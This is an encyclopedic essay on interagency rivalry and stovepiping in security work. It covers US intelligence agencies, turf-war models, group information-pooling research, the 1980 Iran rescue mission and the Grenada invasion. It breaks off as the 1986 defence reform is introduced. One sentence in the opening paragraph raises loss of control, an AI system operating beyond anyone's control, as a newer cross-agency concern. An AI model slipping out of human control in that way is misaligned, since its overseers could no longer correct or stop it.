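# Interagency rivalry and stovepiping in responses to shared security threats

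## How governments divide security work, and what stovepiping means

Interagency rivalry is competition between government bodies over missions, budgets, credit or authority when they face the same problem. Stovepiping is a fault in how information moves through those bodies. Reports either travel up and down inside one organisation without reaching others that need them, or go straight to the top without the checks that analysts normally apply. Both problems do the most damage when a threat spans the responsibilities of several agencies, as when a terrorist trains abroad and strikes at home. A newer concern of this kind is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible.

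Most of the well-documented cases come from the United States, and six of its bodies recur in them:

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects intelligence abroad, chiefly from human sources, and analyses what all the agencies collect.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes, including terrorism and foreign spying inside the country.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts and analyses foreign communications.
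- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, handles borders, transport security and disaster relief.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks.
- The National Security Council (NSC) brings the president together with the heads of the main security departments, and its White House staff coordinates those departments without commanding them.

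### Why states split the work

Governments tend to build separate organisations for recruiting spies, intercepting radio signals and reading satellite photographs, partly because each job takes different skills and machines. According to *How to Do It?*, the chapter on reorganisation in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, this suited the United States well enough during the Cold War. Its agencies were counting Soviet tanks and missiles, which changed slowly, so each agency could do its own part and pass the others a finished report. By 2004 the country had 15 intelligence agencies or parts of agencies, and nobody had planned the set as a whole. *IC21* (1996), a House Intelligence Committee staff review of American intelligence after the Cold War, says that each agency of the time made sense on its own, but that someone starting afresh would probably not choose that combination. It still favours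 letting several departments keep their own analysts, because it values competing analyses.

Other divisions exist to stop any one body from growing too strong. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it denied the agency police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers and any internal security function. Representative Clarence Brown of Ohio wanted good foreign intelligence but did not want a president to have "a gestapo of his own". The Rockefeller Commission's *The Sources of CIA Authority*, part of a 1975 inquiry into the agency's activities at home, identifies a second concern in the same debates: some legislators and witnesses did not want the CIA to invade the FBI's jurisdiction. Because the same clause addressed both concerns, it is hard to tell, decades later, whether an official who defends a boundary is defending liberty or turf, the tasks and powers an agency regards as its own and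 defends against others.

The division between foreign and domestic work also does not follow the border exactly. A suspect whom CIA officers watch in Vienna becomes the FBI's responsibility when he lands in Chicago, but CIA officers can work in Chicago too. In a closed hearing in 1947, a congressman agreed with Allen Dulles, who later ran the agency, that its officers could go there and ask the presidents of machinery firms about their overseas offices. The 1947 act also made an exception for the FBI. Other departments had to open their security intelligence to the head of the CIA, within limits that the president approved. The FBI had to supply essential information only when the CIA's head asked for it in writing, and he was unlikely to ask for a file he did not know existed.

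Germany draws an especially firm line between intelligence and police. In April 1949 the Western Allied military governors let the future federal government set up an office to collect information on subversive activities, but barred the office from having police powers. The BfV, the domestic intelligence service that resulted, says the ban was meant to prevent a new Gestapo, as does the Law Library of Congress. BfV officers cannot arrest anyone or search a home, and they cannot order the police to do so for them, according to the German Interior Ministry's *Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

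The main American barrier between military and civilian security work is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless a statute or the Constitution expressly allows it. According to the Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*, Congress passed it to keep the army from interfering with the establishment of racial segregation in the South, although the wider principle of keeping soldiers out of civilian affairs is older than the act. The Brennan Center counts 26 statutes that authorise exceptions, and the act does not cover National Guard troops under a state governor's command. In December 2025 the Supreme Court rejected the legal theory on which the Trump administration had taken state Guard troops into federal service for some of its most disputed deployments. But the court did not settle when a president may use regular troops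 at home, and other deployments have continued on other legal grounds, as Brookings' *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) describes.

National and local bodies divide the work too. In a federation, the states hold powers that the central government cannot simply take over. Even the United Kingdom, which is not a federation, keeps much of its policing local. *Resources and Links*, published by the domestic intelligence service MI5, lists 43 police forces in England and Wales that the service works with. Ownership also divides the work between public bodies and private companies. An electricity company's engineers may be the first to see an intruder in their control system, while a government agency holds the intelligence on who the intruder is. Neither has to tell the other what it knows unless a specific law requires it.

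All of these divisions create seams, points where one body's authority, knowledge or duty ends and another's begins, so that neither fully covers what crosses them. The 9/11 Commission wrote of "fault lines" and found them within agencies as well as between them. Closing a seam can concentrate too much power in one place, which many of the divisions were meant to prevent. The Commission acknowledged this risk when it proposed a single centre to plan counterterrorism across the whole government.

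### The two senses of stovepiping

A stovepipe is a metal flue that carries smoke straight up and out of a stove. In the horizontal sense of stovepiping, information moves up and down inside one organisation but not across to others that need it. The House Intelligence Committee's staff used the word in 1996 for the separate management of spies, intercepted signals and satellite images. They wrote that a spy's report should ideally prompt someone to take a photograph that could confirm it. But they found that the collectors competed for money and that analysts had trouble using all the types of intelligence together.

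Some of this separation is deliberate. At Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War, people in one hut did not know what people in the next were doing, so a single leak could not expose everything. This practice, called compartmentation or need-to-know, restricts a secret to named people who need it for their work. It is often combined with originator control, the rule that whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may receive it. The opposite approach, need-to-share, presumes that information should reach everyone who might use it unless there is reason to withhold it. The 9/11 Commission favoured a shift towards sharing, arguing that need-to-know works only if somebody can tell in advance who will need a fact.

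In the bypass sense, stovepiping means that raw reports go straight to senior decision-makers without the checks analysts normally apply. Reports are raw until analysts have weighed the source and compared the contents with other evidence. The checks are often simple. A retired CIA officer told *The New Yorker* in 2003 that they include whether the information fits the spy's access, how he behaves and whether he turns up on time for meetings. The Phrase Finder, a website on the origins of expressions, reproduces the passage. The WMD Commission's *Analysis*, part of an official inquiry into American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, says analysts should then tell policymakers what they know, what they do not know, what they think and why.

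An invented case shows how the two senses differ. Customs officers at a port log a container of industrial explosive addressed to a firm called Halden Marine, which turns out to have no office. Their report goes up to customs headquarters and stays there. In the same week, a spy abroad tells the foreign intelligence service that an extremist group has been sending money to Halden Marine, and that report stays inside that service. In this example of horizontal stovepiping, each service has half of a warning and nobody sees both halves.

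Suppose the spy adds a rumour that a neighbouring government is behind the group. Stovepiping in the bypass sense occurs if a presidential aide, who has asked for anything on that neighbour, takes the report to the president the same evening without an analyst's review. An analyst would have pointed out that the spy is a ship's cook who has never met an official of that government, and that his last two stories about it were false. The president hears none of this and moves troops to the border.

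The first failure kept a true fact from a colleague, and the second let an unchecked claim reach a president. The remedies for the two conflict to some extent. Showing more reports to more people sooner makes it more likely that someone will connect the customs file with the spy's report, but it also puts more raw reports in front of people who cannot judge them.

### Four steps of a response

To deal with a threat, a government has to notice it, pool what its different bodies know, decide what to do, and act. Dividing the work among those bodies can disrupt any of these steps.

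Government bodies miss threats when each watches only its own sector. Before September 2001, planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which guards the continent's airspace, considered that hijackers might use an aircraft as a weapon. But they considered only aircraft arriving from overseas, not those taking off inside the country, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004).

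Agencies can fail to pool intelligence even when none of them refuses to share it. The NSA saw itself as a service to customers such as the CIA and tried to answer their requests energetically. It did not think its job included identifying the people in its intercepts on its own initiative, so it "waited to be asked". The 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

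A paper exercise in 1998 exposed a gap at the third step. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, asked officials what they would do if terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The Pentagon could send up fighters, but it would have to ask the president for rules on when to shoot, and there was no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear answer. Everyone in the room knew about the plane, so better information sharing would not have helped.

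At the last step, the body with the plan may not control the people who must carry it out. Governments often name a lead agency, the body formally assigned to direct or coordinate a response in which several take part. The title can mean less than it seems to. The CIA was plainly the lead agency against al-Qaeda before 2001, but only the secretary of defense could pass orders to military forces, and only the Justice Department could decide whether to seek an arrest warrant. The 9/11 Commission thought such departments "legally and politically entitled to have cast-iron pipes of their own". Another solution is unified command, an arrangement in which bodies with separate legal authority set joint objectives and run one operation. (The American military uses the same phrase differently, for a headquarters where one commander controls forces from several services.)

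Identifying which step failed is useful because many reforms address only one. A shared database may help agencies pool information but still leave nobody with the authority to give the order.

### Rivalry and its look-alikes

Rivalry can keep one agency from sharing a warning that another could have used, but so can legal barriers, overload, unclear duties and incompatible systems. A rough test is to ask whether the failure would still have happened if the officials on both sides had liked each other and wanted to help. If so, rivalry did not cause it.

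A BfV officer who does not arrest a suspect is obeying the law, regardless of his relations with the police. Cases are harder when officials believe in a legal barrier that does not exist. The 9/11 Commission attributed some of the failures to share information before the attacks to misunderstandings of the law. Such misunderstandings also give officials who would rather not share information a reason to withhold it.

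Overloaded officials can look indifferent to outsiders. Clarke testified that there were tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorist threats. An official who missed one of them was not necessarily protecting an agency's turf.

Unclear duty is the oldest of the four diagnoses. In 1962 the economist Thomas Schelling, writing about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, described responsibility "so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost". In such cases each body assumes that the job belongs to another, whereas rivals both want it. The two problems need nearly opposite remedies, because a rule that settles who is in charge may end a dispute but will not by itself make anyone look for work that no rule mentions.

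Incompatible systems are the most ordinary reason agencies fail to share information. In 2004 each American agency kept its own database, which outsiders generally could not search. But the 9/11 Commission judged that the technology for searching across agencies already existed and that what was missing was rules for using it. Rivalry can also prolong a technical problem, because an agency that benefits from being the only one able to read its files has little reason to hurry the repair. In a real case, it may therefore be unclear whether the problem would have remained if the agencies had wanted to cooperate.

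### What inquiry reports leave out

Much of the evidence on this comes from official inquiries, which start from a disaster and work backwards. Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, warned that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals", and the 9/11 Commission quoted her before making its own judgments. A missed handoff between agencies can also be a real failure without having caused the deaths that followed. The Commission doubted that putting two of the future hijackers on a watchlist would by itself have prevented the attacks, and it recorded Clarke's admission that his policy advice would not have prevented them even if the new administration had adopted it at once.

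Selection is a worse problem than hindsight because investigators cannot fix it by being careful. Governments rarely appoint a commission to study an attack that did not happen. If a customs officer and an intelligence analyst compare notes by phone and the police seize the container, the public may never hear of it, and probably no one will write a long report on why the two agencies shared what they knew. We therefore cannot learn from inquiry reports how often divided agencies fail. Many of the reports describe information that stayed in one agency's files, but this may be just as common when nothing goes wrong.

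## Why security agencies withhold information and compete

Political scientists, economists and psychologists disagree mainly about motive when they explain why agencies withhold information. Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, distinguish failures in which people do not want to act in the organisation's interest from failures in which they lack the information to do so. These call for different remedies. Rewarding officials for sharing does little when two of them are willing to share but do not realise that their information is related. According to the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a review of social science for American intelligence agencies, such research offers useful generalisations about trade-offs but no ready-made instructions.

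### Missions, territory and autonomy

Much of the writing on government rivalry goes back to Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Allison thought it misleading to explain a government's actions as if one person with one set of aims had chosen them. In his "governmental politics" model, policy results from bargaining among officials who run different departments, see different parts of the problem and judge it partly by what it would mean for their own department. Their judgments may be sincere, since an air force general who has spent thirty years with bombers, for example, will probably believe that bombing works.

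Allison gives the example of a dispute over who should fly a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, after a committee of intelligence officials decided on the flight in early October 1962. The Defense Department wanted an Air Force pilot because a uniformed officer would cause less embarrassment than a CIA pilot if shot down. The CIA replied that this was an intelligence mission and that its own U-2s were better protected against Soviet missiles. Air Force pilots eventually trained on the CIA's aircraft, and one of them photographed the Soviet missile sites about ten days after the committee's decision. Both sides had reasonable arguments, so it is hard to say how much of the dispute was about turf. Max Holland, who later studied the gap in the photographs, attributed more of the delay to the White House and the State Department, which had restricted flights over Cuba in September for fear of losing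 a plane.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected more broadly in 1972 that blaming the bureaucracy can excuse a choice the president made. Presidents appoint most of the officials who do the bargaining and decide which of them to listen to.

Morton Halperin, who had worked at the Pentagon and on the NSC staff, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that the dominant group in each agency has an idea of the agency's "essence", meaning the missions and skills that ought to define it. Officials fight hardest for work close to that essence and may neglect the rest. Air Force officers, for example, cared about flying combat aircraft and much less about carrying the Army's soldiers. Halperin also thought that agencies would often accept a smaller budget in exchange for more control over how they spent it.

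Anthony Downs had already described the struggle as territorial in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1966). Each bureau has a heartland where it alone makes policy. It shares influence with other bureaus in the zones around that heartland, and no bureau dominates the no-man's land beyond them. The borders are vague and shifting, so officials must keep defending them.

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson argued that agency heads who want autonomy should look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organisations that try to take over theirs, avoid work far from their core mission and be wary of joint ventures. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, kept it out of drug enforcement, which would have exposed his agents to bribery. The desire for autonomy can therefore lead agencies to fight over some tasks while none is willing to take on others.

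*Turf Wars* (Herrera, Reuben and Ting, 2016) retells a case, studied earlier by Wilson, in which the budget discouraged sharing. The Drug Enforcement Administration gave its regional offices money for undercover drug purchases according to their past arrests, with larger rewards for more significant ones. A single heroin network might run from Mexico through Detroit to Boston and New York, so several regions would hold leads on it. But an office that shared its leads risked losing the credit, and the money that came with it, to another region. The scheme pushed offices towards arresting street dealers, although most agents would have preferred bigger cases. The agency then set up joint task forces for particular investigations, but regional offices were reluctant to lend them their best people.

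Rivals can also weaken an agency before it opens. Amy Zegart, in *Flawed by Design*, argues that this happened to the main American security bodies of the late 1940s. President Truman wanted an effective foreign policy system, but officials, legislators and military leaders with their own interests obstructed him. The Navy opposed a strong Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the heads of the armed services, so the committee was weak. The Navy, War, State and Justice departments all protected their own intelligence operations, so the CIA began without the legal authority to do its assigned job. In Zegart's view, the Joint Chiefs kept their ineffective design for nearly forty years, and the CIA's analytical branch never recovered. Only the National Security Council overcame its origins, because several presidents used loopholes in the National Security Act of 1947 to remake its staff.

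Zegart's explanation is hard to separate from the fear of a secret police, which was also a reason to limit the CIA in 1947. That fear cannot explain why the Joint Chiefs were weak, although some legislators had a similar worry about a Prussian-style general staff. If Zegart is right, a president who later orders the agencies to cooperate is working against limits that their rivals deliberately secured.

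### The officer's own risk

In practice, an individual officer usually decides whether to pass on a report, and the officer's interests can differ from both the agency's and the country's. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an officer holds a report that another agency might be able to use. If she shares it, there is a 1% chance of a leak, which would do 100 units of damage to her career. If she withholds it, there is a 0.1% chance that the report turns out to have mattered and an inquiry blames her, which would do 200 units of damage.

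Her expected harm from blame is 1 if she shares the information (1% of 100) and 0.2 if she withholds it (0.1% of 200). Sharing therefore carries five times the expected harm for her, even though blame for a missed attack would hurt her twice as much as blame for a leak.

Now suppose the leak would mean a loss of 1,000 for the country, and the attack, which sharing the report would have prevented, a loss of 1,000,000. With the same probabilities, the country's expected loss is 10 if the officer shares the report and 1,000 if she withholds it. Withholding it lowers her own expected loss by 0.8 and raises the country's by 990. She has this incentive even if she is on excellent terms with the other agency and doesn't care about turf.

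The imbalance exists mostly because investigators can often trace a leak to the few people who had the document, whereas others usually don't find out when a useful report stays in a safe. A government could make sharing the better choice for her by cutting the personal penalty for a leak below 20 or by raising the penalty for withholding above 1,000. But the second change would encourage her to forward everything, including reports that nobody needs. The 1% risk of a leak would also rise with the number of readers.

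Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence Failures*, applied the economics of organisations to the September 11 attacks and to the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction. They treat turf wars as a form of "influence activity", the economists' term for efforts to sway a superior's decisions. An agency head might, for instance, hold back a striking report until he can present it himself to the person who sets his budget. This motive could produce both kinds of stovepiping, because an official who wants to impress the president has a reason to keep a report from other agencies and to deliver it before anyone has checked it.

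### A formal model of turf wars

Herrera and colleagues built what they believe is the first formal model of how turf wars arise. One official starts with a task and can keep it, hand it over to a partner or share it with him. Whoever has the task then decides whether to work on it, which takes effort. Both officials care about total output and also want a prize, such as a promotion or public credit, which is worth more when output is higher. An official who has the task alone is certain to win the prize. If they share it, the one who contributes more is more likely to win. The model assumes that each official knows how able the other is and that nobody above them can force them to share.

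In symbols, an official who works produces an output x equal to her ability, a number between 0 and 1, and one who does not work produces nothing. Working costs k. Each official values a unit of total output at m, and the prize is worth β for each unit of total output. When both have the task and the originator works, her expected payoff is

m(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂) × ½(1 + x₁ − x₂) − k

where x₁ is her output and x₂ her partner's. The term that begins with ½ is her chance of winning. If she keeps the task and works alone, she gets (m + β)x₁ − k.

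Take an originator with an ability of 0.75 and a partner with 0.95, and set k at 0.58. Hold the total reward constant, so that 2m + β = 1 and only the weight of the prize changes. The originator's payoffs are then:

| Prize as a share of the total reward | She keeps the task | She shares it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.095 | 0.134 |
| 95% | 0.151 | 0.109 |

The official shares in the first case and keeps the task in the second, even though keeping it cuts the pair's combined payoff from 0.54 to 0.17. If the prize were very small, neither official would find it worthwhile to work. Moderate competition therefore motivates people to work, but more of it can lead them to hoard.

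When the partner is strong, originators of middling ability start turf wars, because they are good enough to manage alone but likely to lose a fair contest. A very able originator shares because she has a good chance of winning anyway, and a weak one shares because she could achieve little alone.

Herrera and colleagues tested this on 192 people at Columbia University in 2013. The participants played 60 rounds for money, each time with a new anonymous partner. Originators of middling ability kept the task at most 8% of the time when the prize made up 80% of the reward or less, but 84% of the time when it made up 95%. Weak and strong originators kept it at most 9% of the time at every prize level. Pairs earned 89% of the highest possible combined payoff where the model predicted collaboration and 31% where it predicted a turf war.

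This is good evidence that people respond to such incentives when they can see the payoffs, but it does not show how large the prize is in a real agency. Officials also deal with the same counterparts for years, unlike people matched with a series of anonymous partners, and this gives them reasons to return favours.

Moving rivals into one organisation may not remove their incentive to compete. Herrera and colleagues note that the CIA's operations and analysis branches have historically been fierce rivals. They also describe PepsiCo, which once owned Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC and ran them as competing divisions. The managers rarely spoke to each other for fear of giving away trade secrets, and the company missed out on an estimated $100 million a year in savings from measures such as joint purchasing.

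### Groups that fail without rivals

People often fail to pool what they know even when they have nothing to gain by withholding it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile contained 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the rest were neutral.

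In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, along with a flattering selection of facts about at least one of his competitors. Together, the members of each group still had all the information. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can identify the best choice only by combining their facts. The experimenters had warned the students that others in their group might know things they did not.

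Candidate A won in 83% of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, and in 18% of the 38 groups whose members had each read only part of the information. Discussion did not correct the bias. In one version, support for the inferior candidate B rose from 61% beforehand to 75% afterward. The seven partly informed groups that chose A each included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

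Stasser and Titus explain this partly by sampling. If each person who knows a fact has, say, a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members has a 76% chance of being mentioned, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members also tend to recall and repeat points that favour the candidate they already prefer.

Later research has mostly supported the finding. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. In the hidden-profile studies, groups spent far more time discussing facts that everyone knew than facts that only one member knew, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. Across all the studies, groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.50 in studies that measured the sharing of facts only some members knew, and 0.32 in studies that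 measured general openness. But it was only 0.21 when performance was measured objectively, such as by profits or a simulation score, so the practical benefit may be smaller than the overall correlation suggests.

In a second meta-analysis, covering 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the right answer with a hidden profile than with full information. But when Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt gave a similar task to small groups of strangers, 23 of the 44 groups they analysed chose correctly (*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, 2024).

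Cooperation and structured discussion both seem to help groups share information. In the studies that Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined, sharing had a correlation of 0.57 with members' cooperativeness and 0.41 with the structure of their discussion. Groups also shared more when their members were similar, so the mixed teams with the most to gain from sharing tended to share less. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked three-person groups to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did better when the critical clues were divided among the members. This finding gives some support to seconding officers to other agencies, where they get to know people before a crisis.

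Security agencies face a harder version of this task. The students sat in one room and knew what they had to decide, but a customs officer and an intelligence analyst may not know that they are working on the same case, and secrecy rules may forbid them to find out. Rivalry presumably makes this worse, but these experiments suggest that even without it, much information would not reach the people who need it.

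### The case for overlap

In a 1969 article on duplication and overlap in public administration, Martin Landau argued that governments need backups, and that reformers who remove every overlap also remove a protection against error. Engineers build backup parts into aircraft for a similar reason, since a system with backups can be more reliable than any of its components. Landau therefore opposed merging agencies to eliminate duplicated work, even though merging seems a natural remedy when divided agencies have so much trouble combining what they know.

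Two agencies can detect more terrorist plots together than either would alone. Suppose each detects 60% of plots and their failures are independent, so that one agency's missing a plot makes the other no more likely to miss it. Then both miss only 16% of plots (40% of 40%), and together they detect 84%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If both agencies rely on the same informant, he can mislead both at once. In the extreme case, the second agency misses exactly the same plots as the first, and the pair still catches only 60%.

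Scott Sagan made this point in a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, and added two others. People may work less hard when they know that someone else is also watching, and managers may take more risks when they feel well protected. Adding guards can also raise the chance that at least one is secretly working for thieves. If each guard had a 1% chance of being an accomplice, a force of ten would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a force of twenty about 18%.

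Reduced effort can cancel the benefit of a second agency. If each agency relaxes because the other exists, and its detection rate falls from 60% to 35%, both will miss about 42% of threats (65% of 65%). Together they catch about 58%, slightly less than the 60% one diligent agency would have caught alone. They would match that agency if each caught about 37%.

Michael Ting, who later worked on the turf-war model, analysed this problem formally in 2003. In his model of redundancy, officials who care about the outcome but dislike effort may leave the work to each other, so adding an agency does not necessarily make success more likely. Whether it helps depends partly on how closely the agencies' aims match those of the politician who oversees them.

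In the turf-war model, one way to limit such shirking is to give credit to whichever agency finds the plot. But if that credit becomes too valuable, each agency has a reason to keep its leads from the other. Keeping both agencies diligent and willing to share therefore requires a reward of roughly the right size, and nobody knows how to measure that in practice. Overlap may be easier to preserve in analysis, where two teams can read the same reports and reach separate conclusions, than in collection, where each may depend on leads the other holds.

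### Rulers who divide their security services on purpose

Some rulers want their security services to distrust each other, because a coup usually requires several armed or well-informed organisations to cooperate or at least stand aside. A ruler who fears a coup can give his services overlapping tasks, make each report separately to him and encourage them to spy on one another. This makes it harder for plotters to coordinate, but also for the officers whose job is to understand what the public is doing.

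Sheena Chestnut Greitens calls this a "coercive dilemma" in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), which compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines under authoritarian rule. She argues that dictators organise their services against whichever threat seems most serious when they take power. Those who mainly fear a coup divide the services and recruit from a narrow group of loyalists, while those who mainly fear a popular uprising prefer a unified service with broader recruitment, because it gathers better intelligence on the population.

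She finds that the divided services tended to be more violent. Officers who could not identify the few people organising the opposition were more likely to arrest or kill more people indiscriminately. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek unified the services in the 1950s, and state violence fell as the services became better informed. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos divided his services and favoured loyalists, and violence increased.

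Dividing the security services did not always protect the ruler. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at dinner, along with the chief of the presidential bodyguard, who was his rival for influence over Park.

Evidence from three countries in one region cannot show how much of the violence came from the way the services were organised, because the strength of the opposition also changed over time. But Greitens could compare the same country before and after a reorganisation, which removes some of the differences that make comparisons between countries unreliable.

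## Rivalry among the US armed services and the Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986

The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 is the best-known American attempt to curb interagency rivalry by law. Congress kept the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps as separate services but changed who commands their forces in the field and what an officer must do to become a general or admiral. Reformers have since tried to apply the same ideas to civilian agencies, with little success.

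### The settlement of 1947

The Army and the Navy fought the Second World War without resolving how to share command, and Congress settled the matter afterwards, according to Locher (2022), who led the Senate staff work behind the 1986 act. The Army wanted one department under one military chief. The Navy feared that such a chief would take away its aircraft and Marines, and it got most of what it wanted. The National Security Act of 1947 placed a secretary of defense above the services but gave him little power over them.

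The Joint Chiefs of Staff shared a staff of at most 100 officers. Congress added a chairman in 1949 but gave him no vote. The chiefs preferred to act only when they all agreed, so they tended to recommend what none of them opposed. Each chief also ran his own service, and if he agreed to give up one of its missions, he had to face the officers who had lost it.

In 1958 Congress took the service departments out of the chain of command for operations. Forces in the field now answered to multi-service unified commands, most of them responsible for one region. But the services still paid, equipped and promoted everyone in those forces, so an Army colonel on a joint staff knew that the Army would largely decide whether he became a general.

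### The Iran rescue mission, April 1980

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The rescue plan called for eight Navy helicopters to fly nearly 600 nautical miles from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to a desert landing site called Desert One. There they would refuel from C-130 transport planes and pick up the Army's Delta Force. The planners had decided that the mission needed at least six working helicopters to continue.

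On the night of April 24, 1980, the mission lost the use of three of its eight helicopters. One crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning of rotor-blade failure, another turned back in a dust cloud when its instruments failed, and a third helicopter reached Desert One with a broken hydraulic pump. With only five helicopters still usable, the commander called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a C-130 and eight men died.

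The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) contains the findings of six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway. They attributed the mission's cancellation directly to an unexpected number of helicopter failures and poor visibility. They unanimously concluded that no single action or omission had caused the failure, and that none of their alternatives would have guaranteed success.

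The planners could have allowed for more breakdowns. Holloway's group thought that a planner free of other constraints would have wanted at least ten helicopters, and up to twelve based on peacetime reliability figures. If each helicopter had an 80% chance of arriving in working order and breakdowns were independent, at least six of eight would arrive in working order about 80% of the time, and at least six of ten about 97%. The dust cloud weakens the assumption of independence because it affected the whole formation. *Nimitz* had room for more helicopters, but the planners worried that a larger force would give the operation away.

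Secrecy also kept useful information from the crews. The planners had a table showing how often suspended dust occurred along the route, but the pilots had never heard of the problem. They got forecasts through an intelligence officer and had no direct contact with the weather team. The pilot who turned back was about 25 minutes from clear air. The crew of the lead C-130 knew the weather at Desert One was good, but because of strict limits on radio use, nobody told him. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known, which would have given the force its sixth helicopter.

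The force was also poorly organised. The Joint Chiefs set aside an existing plan for a joint counterterrorist force and started from scratch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One* attributes this, too, to the need for extreme secrecy. A senior Marine officer believed he was in charge of the helicopters, while the overall commander may have thought otherwise. The force never held a full rehearsal, and at Desert One some pilots did not recognise the men giving them orders.

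It is harder to show that rivalry between the services caused any of this. Critics have pointed to the mixture of Navy helicopters, Marine pilots and Air Force transports as a sign that every service wanted a part. Holloway's group found practical reasons for the choice of helicopter, which had the range and could fit below deck on a carrier. The group would have used more pilots from the Air Force, which had 96 who were current in long-range flight and aerial refuelling on similar helicopters. But it saw no evidence that other crews would have done better that night.

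William Odom was much harsher in *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, a 1980 memo to the president's national security adviser. He blamed interservice rivalry for preventing an effective joint task force in 1977, and said that the Navy habitually avoided appointing commanders to joint organisations because it did not want to become entangled in them. Odom was an Army officer arguing for a new Middle East command and a stronger central staff, and he admitted that he had encouraged confidence in the mission. Holloway was a retired admiral reporting to the Joint Chiefs. Their accounts are compatible if rivalry had left the country without a standing force and secrecy then made the improvised one worse.

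### Grenada, October 1983

On October 25, 1983, American forces invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada after a faction of its Marxist government had killed the prime minister. About 8,000 troops took part. They won within days and rescued nearly 600 Americans, many of them medical students. Nineteen of the troops died.

Many of the US units that invaded Grenada in 1983 could not talk to each other, and some troops relied on tourist maps. Navy radios did not work with the Army's secure radios, so soldiers within sight of warships had to wait for more distant aircraft, according to Cole's *Operation Urgent Fury* (1997), the official Joint Staff history. Paratroopers sent some requests for naval fire to Fort Bragg in North Carolina, which relayed them to the ships by satellite, according to Stewart's Army history, also titled *Operation Urgent Fury*.

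Command was also divided, with no single officer in charge of the ground forces. The Joint Chiefs gave the north of the island to the Marines and the south to the Army, both under an admiral whose staff had little experience of land warfare. On the fourth day an Army battalion unexpectedly met Marines at a hotel near the capital, and Stewart thinks only luck kept them from shooting at each other. The planners also left out the XVIII Airborne Corps, the headquarters that normally arranged transport, supplies and communications for the paratroopers.

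At least one dispute plainly arose from rivalry between the services. General Norman Schwarzkopf, an Army adviser to the admiral, wanted Marine helicopters to carry Army Rangers to a campus where students were waiting. He recalled in his memoirs that a Marine colonel refused to fly soldiers until Schwarzkopf threatened him with a court martial.

Many of the other problems were due to haste. The staffs had only a few days to plan and did not know that the medical school had a second campus. Communications planners ran out of time to issue common codes and procedures. Another week might have been enough to issue them, but it would not have made the radios compatible, because the services had bought different equipment over many years.

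Accounts differ on why a Navy jet mistakenly attacked an Army brigade headquarters, wounding 17 soldiers, one of whom later died. Cole blames a coordination failure by a liaison team that lacked the Army's communications instructions. In Stewart's account, the pilot made several practice runs over the right target and then drifted off it when he fired.

Some critics thought the operation involved too many services. A Cato Institute paper quotes the defence analyst William Lind, who charged that the Joint Chiefs had overruled a smaller plan and demanded a role for all four services. Cole credits the Chiefs with a better reason, which is that the available Marine battalion could not cover every target and there were too few Rangers to make up the difference. His account may favour the Chiefs because his main sources were Joint Staff files and interviews, but the Chiefs also rejected a proposal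 to mix Marines and Rangers in the same units.

### The fight over reform

General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had called for reform in 1982, before Grenada. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Defense Organization* (1985), the staff study that Locher directed, made 91 recommendations. Its main criticism was that service interests shaped defence programmes more than strategic needs did. It also found, as Halperin had, that services tended to neglect work they saw as outside their mission.

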